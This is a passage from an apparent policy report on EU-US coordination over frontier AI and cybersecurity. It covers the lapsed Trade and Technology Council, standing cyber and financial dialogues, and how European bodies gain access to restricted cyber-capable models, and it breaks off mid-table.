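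The group was much less useful when the US made a rule that affected Europeans themselves. The founding statement had recognised the importance of consulting before either side introduced controls outside the multilateral regimes, though only "where appropriate and feasible". In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and AI models. The rule put ten EU countries, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, in a favoured tier and the other 17 in a lower one with India, Israel and Singapore. Institut Montaigne concludes that the US acted unilaterally and bypassed the council. The Trump administration withdrew the rule within months.

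The Europeans had no effective say over a rule that split their single market in two, even though the administration was friendly, the officials knew one another, and they had a text that mentioned prior consultation. For anyone designing a new forum, this is the most awkward fact in the council's history.

### Why it stopped meeting

The council also failed to settle the main transatlantic economic dispute, which was over the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The act gave large American subsidies to clean technology, but much of the money was available only for products made in North America. One European participant told Institut Montaigne that the law was "the opposite of convergence". The council's climate group could not agree on how to measure the carbon footprint of traded goods, and talks outside the council on steel and aluminium tariffs had little success.

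Part of the trouble was that Commission specialists in climate and industry often faced generalists from the State Department. *The Tech and Trade Council*, a paper from the Brussels free-trade think tank ECIPE, blames the council's design, arguing that ten workstreams with no agreed trade-offs between them "can meander on forever".

The two sides made more progress on narrow subjects with an obvious use. They adopted a common charging standard for electric lorries, starting from a protocol that industry had already developed. They also set up an early-warning system for chip shortages, which proved useful for monitoring the gallium and germanium markets. A European official told Institut Montaigne that the Commission had learned more about supply chains from the US than from Europe's own companies, because American law can compel firms to share this information.

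In Leuven, with elections due on both sides, the ministers promised to spend the rest of 2024 asking businesses and other interested groups about the council's future. The Commission ordered a report and held a two-day workshop that September, according to its *EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council (TTC) Stakeholder Consultation Summary Report*. No treaty required a seventh meeting, and neither side called one after Trump won the US election.

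In March 2025, *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (Wójtowicz, 2025) described the council's successes as limited. That month, the EU's trade commissioner and von der Leyen's chief of staff travelled to Washington but could not get a meeting with the national security adviser. In May, Institut Montaigne called the council "effectively defunct", although nobody had formally closed it.

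### The AI summits, the G7 and the UN

While the council was still meeting, governments began a separate series of summits on AI. The UK held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea followed in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026.

At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and a group of governments agreed to link their AI testing institutes. The Paris summit shifted towards investment and wider use of AI, and the US and the UK declined to sign its closing statement. The New Delhi summit put development and access for poorer countries near the centre of its agenda. The summits' steadiest product has been the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley governments commissioned from a team of scientists led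 by Yoshua Bengio and which has continued as the agenda changed from summit to summit.

The G7 has worked on AI since 2023, when it began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. It later added a reporting framework, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which companies describe how they follow the code. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the framework was updated in May 2026, around a meeting of G7 digital ministers. None of the texts from the leaders' meeting in Evian a month later mentioned the process. The leaders did agree on child safety online and, as *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (iTnews) reports, on studying the economic effects of frontier models.

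The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is much newer. It held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after Fable 5 came back online. All 193 member states had a place, and six months of consultations had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments' top priority was help with building their own capacity, while most other groups put safety first. The US sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth, and the EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom.

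A separate 40-member UN scientific panel presented its first report there and made no policy recommendations, to keep its evidence out of politics. Tanner and Kerry point out that the panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The same account comes from an unofficial channel, the Forum for Cooperation on AI. Two think tanks, Brookings in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, have run it since 2020. It brings together companies, researchers and officials from the US, the EU, the UK and several other governments. Participants may repeat what they hear but may not reveal who said it. At its meeting on 23 July 2026, speakers said that many countries in Pax Silica wanted reassurance about access to American models after the hold on Fable 5. Most participants also saw a need for independent evaluators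 in addition to the government institutes.

It is a good place to learn what officials privately worry about, and it continued through two changes of administration in Washington, but it can't commit anyone to anything. Brookings also takes general donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, though it says donors do not influence its authors' findings.

### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round. The one firm result that year was an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, written for Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, said that recent engagement had "yielded little other than frustration".

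US and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on the Sunday before the summit, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). After the summit, the US announced a dialogue and an AI incident channel with China, its main rival, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). As far as the public record shows, the EU still had no such channel with the US.

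Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also wanted humans always involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The incident channel is less than three months old, so it is too early to tell whether it will last.

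### Do technical channels last longer?

The record only partly supports the view, common among people who work on these bodies, that a channel lasts when it has technical work to do and lapses when it depends on ministers. Institut Montaigne takes a similar view, recommending direct contact between agencies instead of broad political meetings twice a year.

| Channel | What kept it going | What happened | Fits the claim? |
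|---|---|---|---|
| TTC ministerial meetings | Five senior politicians | No meeting after April 2024 | Yes |
| TTC exchanges on export licences | Officials' daily work | Continued into early 2025 without the ministers | Yes, at least for a time |
| TTC expert groups on AI | Definitions, metrics, risk tracking | Last known results in April 2024 | No |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | OECD staff and company reports | Updated in 2026 although leaders ignored it | Yes |
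| AI summits | Host governments | Four summits, with a new agenda each time | No |
| G7 summits | Heads of government | 52nd summit in 2026 | No |
| US-China talks in Geneva | One meeting of officials | No second round | Unclear |

The TTC's AI experts are the counter-example most similar to the proposed forum. They had a long list of technical work, most of it unfinished, but that did not keep the group going. A licensing officer has to decide on applications whether or not a transatlantic council exists, and benefits from knowing what the other side refused. But nobody at a US agency needed the shared repository of AI metrics for their daily work, so it was easy to drop when ministers stopped asking about it.

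The G7 has depended entirely on heads of government since the 1970s, and it outlasts them because the presidency rotates and each host wants a success. The AI summits also rotate hosts, which keeps the meetings going but does little to finish earlier work, since each new host has good reason to start something of its own.

CAISI and the EU's AI Office share more regular work than they did in 2024, because the AI Office now supervises the companies whose models CAISI tests. That gives a technical group on testing a better chance of surviving a change of government than the TTC's AI experts had. But a group that survives may still achieve little. Export-control officials on both sides were still talking in February 2025, when the EU adopted its sixteenth package of sanctions against Russia. The United States announced no new measures that day, because the president's policy had changed and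 the officials had nothing left to coordinate.

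## How standing cyber and financial dialogues work

Cyber diplomats and financial regulators from the US and the EU began meeting regularly years before the Trade and Technology Council existed. The financial regulators still meet about twice a year, and their June 2026 meeting ended two days before the suspension. Since December 2023, the cyber dialogue has published no joint statement that is easy to find. The US agency that handled much of the practical cooperation has since laid off most of the staff who worked with foreign partners.

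### The EU-US Cyber Dialogue

Diplomats lead the Cyber Dialogue, although cybersecurity agencies attend. Three officials chaired the ninth meeting, in Brussels on 6 and 7 December 2023. They came from the US State Department, the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, and the Commission's digital department. In 2019 the US side also included the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Commerce, according to EEAS's *Joint Elements Statement on the Sixth EU-U.S. Cyber Dialogue* (2019). Member states may send observers, and the EEAS counted 19 of them at the third meeting, in December 2016. Between the third and ninth meetings, the dialogue met every fourteen months on average.

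The joint statement from the ninth meeting, in EEAS's *The European Union and the United States hold the 9th Cyber Dialogue* (2023), mostly lists views exchanged and commitments reaffirmed. The two sides condemned attacks on supply chains and critical infrastructure, compared positions on cyber talks at the UN, and explored how to bring their rules on reporting cyber incidents closer together. They also agreed to cooperate more on AI security and on encryption that quantum computers could not break. None of this created a legal duty, and the concrete results were a pilot exchange programme for officials and a working arrangement between the two cybersecurity agencies.

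Progress between meetings could be slow. In 2023 the two sides were discussing how to recognise each other's security labels for internet-connected devices. In August 2025 they promised to negotiate a cybersecurity mutual recognition agreement. Ten months later, the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, in *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026), was still proposing what the first stage should contain.

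Washington was due to host the tenth EU-US cyber dialogue in 2024. Officials may have met without publishing a statement. If they did not meet, the Trump administration's cuts cannot be the original reason, because Joe Biden was still president in 2024. The EU has continued similar dialogues with the UK in December 2025 and Japan in January 2026, according to the EEAS notices *EU-UK* and *Cyber* (2026). The US also still holds security talks with the EU. Counter-terrorism officials from both sides met in Washington on 24 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, as the EEAS reported in *Counter-terrorism* (2026).

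Chris Painter, who co-chaired the third dialogue for the State Department, later co-wrote *Resetting Cyber Relations with the United States* (Pawlak and Painter, 2026), which found that the current administration had kept most of Washington's old positions on cyber policy but no longer supported the institutions. In January 2026 it left dozens of organisations and coalitions, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. It prefers to work with single countries or small groups, and it remains active in the G7 Cyber Expert Group and in the Tallinn Mechanism, through which allies coordinate civilian cyber aid to Ukraine. Pawlak and Painter think Europeans have the best chance of keeping Washington engaged if they choose practical problems that it also wants to solve, such as ransomware. A two-day dialogue covering every cyber topic does not fit that approach very well.

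### ENISA and CISA

The ninth dialogue produced a working arrangement between ENISA and its US counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). ENISA announced that American representatives could join some EU-wide exercises and training, and that the two agencies would compare how they put cyber laws into practice and share knowledge about threats more systematically. Their earlier exchanges about threats had been "ad hoc" and had covered "basic" ones. The announcement included no requirement that either agency warn the other of an attack, and no time limit for doing so.

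The agencies were to draw up a work plan and report regularly to the Cyber Dialogue. If the dialogue no longer meets, they can't report to it and are under less pressure to make progress.

ENISA also has little freedom to negotiate. In its January 2026 international strategy, ENISA (2026) wrote that it needs the Commission's prior approval for some work with foreign partners, coordinates with the EEAS, and must not appear to commit the EU to international obligations. These limits matter little when technicians compare threat reports. In June, however, an ENISA official who reached the right person in Washington could have explained why the agency wanted Mythos 5, but could not have offered anything in return.

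CISA shrank sharply during 2025. Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025) quotes a news site whose source said about 774 employees took a buyout offer. The White House then proposed a 62 percent budget cut for the Stakeholder Engagement Division, which runs CISA's partnerships at home and abroad, according to TechTarget. In October, during the government shutdown, the division's staff were among those who received layoff notices, Government Executive (2025) reported. A spokesperson for the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, said the layoffs would help get the agency "back on mission".

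SC Media's *CISA division layoffs threaten federal cyber mandate* reported that CISA's International Affairs unit would have nobody left by December. In February 2026, Security Management's *CISA’s Effectiveness Erodes* still described nearly the whole division as laid off. Federal News Network published *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* that April.

The arrangement with ENISA formally remains in place. In the January strategy, ENISA wrote that it "is continuing" its cooperation with Ukraine but "is looking to continue" its cooperation with the US. The agencies have not disclosed how much they still exchange.

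CISA has also lost influence over US AI policy. Executive Order 14409 had made it one of three agencies designing the review of frontier models, but it was not on the White House task force announced in October (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). In November its acting chief told senior staff to make partnerships one of their priorities (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). Even so, a European government that built its side of an AI forum around CISA would be relying on an agency with few staff to respond to it and little say over AI policy.

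European and American defenders also share a tool that doesn't depend on diplomatic talks. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which the US government funds, gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that a hospital in Lyon and a manufacturer in Texas know they are fixing the same one. The German Marshall Fund's *Cybersecurity Explainer* counts American support for vulnerability databases among Europe's less visible dependencies. In 2025 ENISA took on a coordinating role in the programme for European authorities and launched a European database of its own, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). Because people use the programme every working day, both sides have a stronger reason to maintain it than to keep issuing a yearly statement.

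### Advisories, attributions and the British connection

When several governments find the same hackers in their networks, their agencies can publish a joint advisory, a technical document for defenders that describes how the attackers get in, what traces they leave and how to get them out. One agency usually writes a draft, and the others add what they know and decide whether to sign. Companies do not have to follow the advice unless a law requires it.

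In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries signed an advisory on Chinese state hackers who had broken into telephone networks around the world. The intrusions had been public knowledge since the previous autumn, so the advisory was not an early warning. The European signatories were national cyber and intelligence agencies from the UK, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Poland, Finland and the Czech Republic. No EU body signed. By the time the advisory came out, hundreds of people had left CISA, but the NSA and the FBI also work on joint advisories, so the practice does not depend on one agency's international office.

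An attribution is a political statement publicly blaming a state for an attack. The US, the UK and the EU took eleven weeks to blame Russia for the attack on the Viasat satellite network that accompanied the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The EU's wording is often weaker because all 27 member states have to accept it. When Washington and London blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state for breaking into Microsoft's email servers in 2021, the EU said only that the activity came "from the territory of China".

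Intelligence agencies exchange much more than this in secret, and the UK has the closest ties with Washington. The two countries share the results of their work on foreign communications, unless they agree to exclude something, under an agreement their intelligence boards signed in 1946. No legislature ratified the agreement, and both countries published it in 2010. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the NSA's British partner, so the people who defend British networks work for an agency that takes part in this exchange. The EU has no comparable intelligence service, and its agreement with Washington on classified information covers how each side protects secrets but not which ones it shares.

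France and Germany also have strong intelligence ties with the United States. The Cipher Brief's *Trump and Europe’s Intelligence Sharing Problem* recalls that American cooperation with France's foreign intelligence service stayed close during the dispute over Iraq, and that cooperation with Germany survived the news that the NSA had tapped Angela Merkel's phone. The German Marshall Fund paper on the June suspension found that trust between the two sides' cyber communities "remained robust", though it presents no evidence from the agencies. The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure*, an opinion piece, argues that political interference in the US agencies is now eroding this trust. Outsiders cannot easily test either view.

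These ties would be of limited help in an AI dispute. Intelligence partners usually need the consent of the service that supplied information before they can pass it on. A British official who knew the secret grounds for an American restriction might therefore be unable to mention them in a meeting with the Commission. Europeans also have trouble sharing information among themselves, and EU auditors warned in September that these gaps were holding back the response to major cyber incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident Response*).

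### The Joint Financial Regulatory Forum

The European Commission and the US Treasury co-chaired the EU-US Joint Financial Regulatory Forum in Brussels on 9 and 10 June 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Statement on the EU-U.S. Joint Financial Regulatory Forum* (2026) lists six public bodies on each side. The European Central Bank and the EU authorities for banking, securities markets, insurance and failing banks joined the Commission. The Federal Reserve, two other bank regulators and the regulators of securities and derivatives joined the Treasury. The participants discussed nine subjects, including digital money, bank capital and money laundering. Officials spoke only about matters their own agency was responsible for.

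The forum has outlasted several changes of government. Its predecessor began in 2002, and the European Commission's *Joint Statement on the EU-U.S. Joint Financial Regulatory Forum* (2024) describes a meeting in Washington in December 2024, a few weeks before Trump returned to office. The participants expected to meet again in late 2026.

One item on the June agenda shows how they deal with conflicting rules. When a large European bank fails, the authorities can turn some of its debt into shares, so that investors bear the losses and the bank can keep operating. This "bail-in" may have to happen over a weekend. If some investors are American, the new shares may count as securities offered in the United States. US law normally requires the issuer to register such securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which takes far longer than a weekend. European authorities could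 therefore cause a breach of US securities law by following their own law on bank failures.

The forum could not change either law. At the June meeting, the EU welcomed the SEC's commitment to prepare a recommendation for a possible exemption. The SEC would still have to propose a rule, take comments and vote. This process is slow, but it puts the problem in front of the agency that can fix it, before a bank fails. The Americans asked how EU insurance rules treat bonds backed by a US government mortgage agency.

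Some conflicts stay on the agenda for years. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. European banks have complained about it ever since, and the US side gave an update on it in June.

The US and the EU keep attending their financial dialogue because each supervises the other's firms. The Federal Reserve oversees Deutsche Bank's American business, and the European Central Bank oversees JPMorgan's large subsidiary in Frankfurt. If one regulator writes a careless rule or keeps quiet about a bank in trouble, the other can retaliate by doing the same.

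The June meeting opened on the day Anthropic released Fable 5. The regulators discussed AI in financial services and how firms keep running when their systems fail, but their joint statement does not mention the risk of suddenly losing access to a model. Two days after the meeting ended, European banks lost access to Fable 5 in the suspension. The Commerce Department, which issued the June order, has no seat in the forum.

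### What would carry over to frontier AI

None of these channels could have stopped the June order, and only some of them work at anything like its speed.

| Channel | What passes through it | How fast | Known activity in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-US Cyber Dialogue | Policy views and plans for joint work | About every 14 months until 2023 | No joint statement found |
| ENISA-CISA arrangement | Training, legal practice, basic threat information | As needed, with no deadline | Still in ENISA's strategy; CISA's international staff laid off |
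| Joint advisories | Attackers' methods and how to stop them | Often months after discovery | Still appearing in August 2025 |
| US-UK intelligence agreement | Secret intelligence | Continuously | Mostly secret |
| Joint Financial Regulatory Forum | Planned rules and conflicts between them | About twice a year | Met in June 2026 |

The financial forum's membership would be worth copying. A coordinating department chairs for each side, but the agencies that write and enforce the rules also attend and answer for them. An AI forum with similar membership would need to include the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, alongside the agencies that test models.

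The financial dialogue's way of handling conflicting rules could also work for frontier AI. Since August, the EU AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate frontier models itself. If Commerce sent another letter like June's during an evaluation, the developer might have to either refuse access to the Commission's evaluators, who are foreign persons, or break US export law. Officials could find that conflict in advance, as the bank regulators did with bail-ins, and ask Commerce to prepare an exemption for official evaluators.

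This mutual dependence would be harder to reproduce in an AI forum. American companies build most of the leading models, so the Commission supervises several American developers, while the US government has few European ones to worry about and would have less to lose than the Commission by staying away. The Commission's new powers over American companies in the EU market give the US government some reason to attend, though a White House that dislikes those powers might prefer to attack them through trade policy.

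Cyber cooperation rests on a different interest. In its plan for 2025 and 2026, CISA (2025) aims to reduce risks to foreign systems that American infrastructure depends on. If a Dutch port repairs a flaw that Chinese hackers were using, American shippers are safer and Washington has given up nothing. An AI forum could treat stolen models and AI-run attacks the same way. But in June the Europeans wanted to know what the US government itself was planning, and why it had included them. Agencies that readily share details of a Russian attack have much less reason to tell a partner about a restriction that will hurt it, especially if the partner might lobby against the restriction or warn the company.

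Because so few companies develop frontier models, officials could hardly discuss a dangerous new ability in one without everyone in the room knowing whose model it was. Financial regulators, by contrast, can spend two days on general rules, and their June statement names no bank. Officials in an AI forum might also learn about a company's security flaws or an approaching ban before its investors did, and sometimes before the company itself. Bank supervisors routinely handle such secrets under laws that punish leaks, and an AI forum would need similar rules before a developer or a licensing officer would share much with it.

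## Access to restricted models

A company in Europe can use most frontier models by opening an account and paying. For a restricted model, it needs the developer's approval, and for the newest ones the US government may also have a say. The EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate over access for months. A forum could shorten some of these steps, but private companies control others.

### The developers' programmes

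Anthropic decides who joins Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws with the Mythos models. It started in April 2026 with about 50 partners, who had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, after weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. Many of the new members run power, water, health or telephone networks, or maintain software those networks depend on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not set out.

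European firms could therefore join before any government had a scheme for allies, provided Anthropic picked them. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports that the Financial Times named 14 countries in the expansion. Seven were EU members: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools. It planned to reach more of them through a Cyber Verification Program, which would approve organisations for specific defensive tasks.

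OpenAI takes applications for its programme, Daybreak, whose main benefit is fewer refusals. Public models often refuse to analyse malware because the request could come from a defender or a criminal, and OpenAI relaxes those safeguards for users it has checked. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, covers work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and is open to individuals, companies and governments. The upper tier, Daybreak Red, is for approved organisations that need to test whether an intruder could exploit a flaw. It includes specialised models that are unavailable to the public, though the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

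When deciding who gets access, OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A paid contract does not guarantee access. According to its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI is offering $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups including infrastructure operators and community banks. The page does not specify whether European organisations qualify.

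### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The US government's role comes mainly from section 3 of the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The section starts with a classified test of how well a model can carry out or support cyber operations. Officials set a threshold, and the director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model reaches it and is therefore a "covered frontier model". The test concerns only cyber abilities, so a model would not be covered for having dangerous knowledge of biology.

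A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that the developer and the government select together to protect critical infrastructure. Press accounts usually describe this as 30 days before release, but the partners get the model before the public does, and the order sets no limit on how long their head start may last. A European company that is not a partner could therefore wait the 30 days and then an unknown further period.

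Ferren and Nguyen explain in *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* that the delay gives defenders a powerful model first, so they can try to repair their software before attackers have anything similar. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, but Trump withdrew it over concerns that this would slow American companies in competing with China. Ferren doubts that the head start will achieve much in the long run, since many organisations are slow to install patches and other developers may soon match the model.

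The reasoning behind the head start applies to allies too. European and American hospitals run much of the same software, and a flaw left unrepaired in Lyon can give criminals a way into a supplier in Ohio. But the order mentions neither allies nor foreign users. Its examples of infrastructure operators that should get help are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, all evidently American.

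The wording is voluntary throughout. Section 3(c) adds that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model, but read literally, that limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the export powers the Commerce Department used ten days later. Under the same section, the order creates no legally enforceable rights, so no company, European or American, could sue for a place among the trusted partners.

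### The framework nobody has published

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that the White House would not share something with everyone merely because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

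White House staff showed the final text to a group of companies the next day. According to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026), the staff did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even those companies have been working largely from memory. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to the arrangement.

People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework. It covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. It defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk", and one source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". During the government's 30 days, covered models would be kept in high-security environments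 with detailed logs of who used them, and several agencies would take part in the review, as Axios' August *Scoop* (2026) reported.

None of these leaks made clear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner under the US scheme. The European Union declined to comment when Axios asked, and the United Kingdom did not respond (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). American companies knew little more. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although outsiders did not understand how the programme worked.

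In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed several unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*, including whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a British or EU agency could sign an agreement with a developer and later find that the developer's earlier commitment to Washington prevents it from honouring the agreement.

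### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

The government was limiting releases before the framework existed. In late June the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first such request to an American company before a launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the day before the news broke. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

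OpenAI complied on 26 June and told the government who the partners were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI also objected publicly, saying this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for general release.

Critics on both sides of politics call this de facto licensing. On the day of the limited launch, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, described "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, reached the same conclusion after the August meetings. It argued that the government now sets the standards, influences who gets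 early access and decides when the public may have a model, and that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to grant that power openly and temporarily, with public disclosure and court review.

The administration's formal answer is section 3(c) of the order, and officials still call the framework voluntary. Someone familiar with the GPT-5.6 request defended it to Axios on narrower grounds, saying the government stepped in because it wanted adequate safeguards for a model with "Mythos-like" abilities, not because it was taking a heavier hand generally.

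In practice, the critics have the stronger argument. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, unlike a company that needs a licence. But in the June suspension the Commerce Department had shown that it could stop a rival's exports with one letter, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a request it disliked. For European users, an informal system may be worse than licensing. An applicant for an export licence can expect a decision eventually, but a bank left off an unpublished list may never learn that anyone considered it.

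### How ENISA got Mythos 5

ENISA's case shows that the last step, an agreement with a foreign public body, can take months even when both sides want one. Anthropic had invited the agency by early June. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). That was three months after Anthropic's selected partners received the model (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

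Abdullahi points out in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* (2026) that access lets ENISA check for itself how well the model finds and exploits flaws, instead of relying on Anthropic's assessments. But Anthropic already had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). OpenAI had been quicker to provide access, and Regnier said ENISA already had that company's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

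The June export controls can account for only a small part of the delay. After they ended, another ten weeks passed before the Commission could announce anything. Public accounts of the negotiations do not explain the rest. Anthropic's security requirements may have taken time to meet, and ENISA may have needed the Commission's approval.

A transatlantic forum would probably have done little about those ten weeks directly, since the negotiation was between an EU agency and a private company. It could help by drafting a standard agreement for public bodies, so that the next negotiation does not start from nothing. Such an agreement would need to cover successor models, because ENISA spent the summer negotiating over a version that was out of date when it arrived.

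### The EU's action plan of July 2026

The European Commission published its own response, the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 7 July, while those talks were still going on. The plan contains nine measures and no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. The measure most relevant to access is a European "blueprint", which the Commission will write with ENISA. It is meant to help public bodies and companies obtain advanced AI for cybersecurity on clear terms.

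The plan also provides for a secure platform where organisations in energy, transport, health, finance and public administration can test AI tools before using them on live systems (the European Commission's official summary, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*). The Commission will also fund an EU capacity to evaluate models, which should be working in 2027 (CADE's *European Commission presents action plan on cybersecurity and AI*).

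Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, observed that the plan offers mostly recommendations while Brussels relies on negotiated access to American models. The criticism is fair, because a plan written in Brussels binds neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department. It could still be useful in a forum, because American officials would have a definite proposal to accept or reject if the EU had already agreed which of its organisations needed restricted models and how they would protect those models.

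### What became of the G7's trusted partners

The closest governments have come to a joint scheme was a dinner conversation on Monday 15 June, at the opening of the G7 summit in Evian. Representatives of several countries raised with Lutnick the idea of giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. They argued that allies with better models could build better defences against China and other rivals. The Financial Times first reported the conversation, and three diplomats then confirmed it to Reuters, whose story Arab News carried as *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One of the diplomats said the partners could be countries or companies.

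The White House did not commit itself. An official told Reuters that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies". The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described the talks as exploratory, with nothing agreed. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), from the partisan conservative outlet Human Events, relayed a contrary report of 16 June that the administration would refuse them access.

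No agreement on the allied scheme has become public since. The scheme probably lost urgency once Lutnick had withdrawn the controls. Washington still uses the phrase "trusted partners", but now mainly to mean organisations chosen by the US government and the developers. If an American official promises progress on trusted partners, European diplomats should ask which scheme the official means.

### A grid operator applies

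A hypothetical Belgian company runs the electricity grid for two million people and wants to find weak points in the software that controls its substations. Glasswing would probably not select it, because an attack on the company would affect far fewer than 100 million people, so the company turns to Daybreak instead.

One of the company's administrators applies to OpenAI, describing the security team, the planned work and the account it will use. Daybreak Blue would be enough for analysing suspicious files and checking patches with some models, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue. The company needs Red if it wants Astra's help in proving that an intruder could open a circuit breaker.

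If OpenAI approves, the company may use the tool only for its own security work, and only on systems that it owns, runs or has explicit permission to test. For GPT-6 Cyber, it must also pass a check of its security set-up and connect from approved internet addresses. OpenAI does not automatically promise Daybreak customers that it will keep no copies of what they send. Unless the company arranges that separately, descriptions of weak points in the Belgian grid could remain on an American company's servers. The national cyber agency would want to know about that beforehand.

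OpenAI's published rules mention no US government role in these approvals. But for a new model released under the August framework, the company might also need a place on the American list, which has no published application process.

Suppose the company gets through all this and finds 40 flaws. It has repaired 15 of them when the Commerce Department restricts exports of the model. OpenAI would have to end the company's access, leaving it with 25 known flaws and without the tool it was using to check the repairs. Its contract would not help, and neither the Belgian government nor the Commission would have an agreed person to call.

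### What a forum would have to decide

The existing arrangements leave most of this Belgian company's questions to the developer or to officials it cannot reach.

| Question | Glasswing | Daybreak | US government's trusted-partner list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Individuals (Blue only), companies and governments | Criteria unpublished; foreign governments uncertain |
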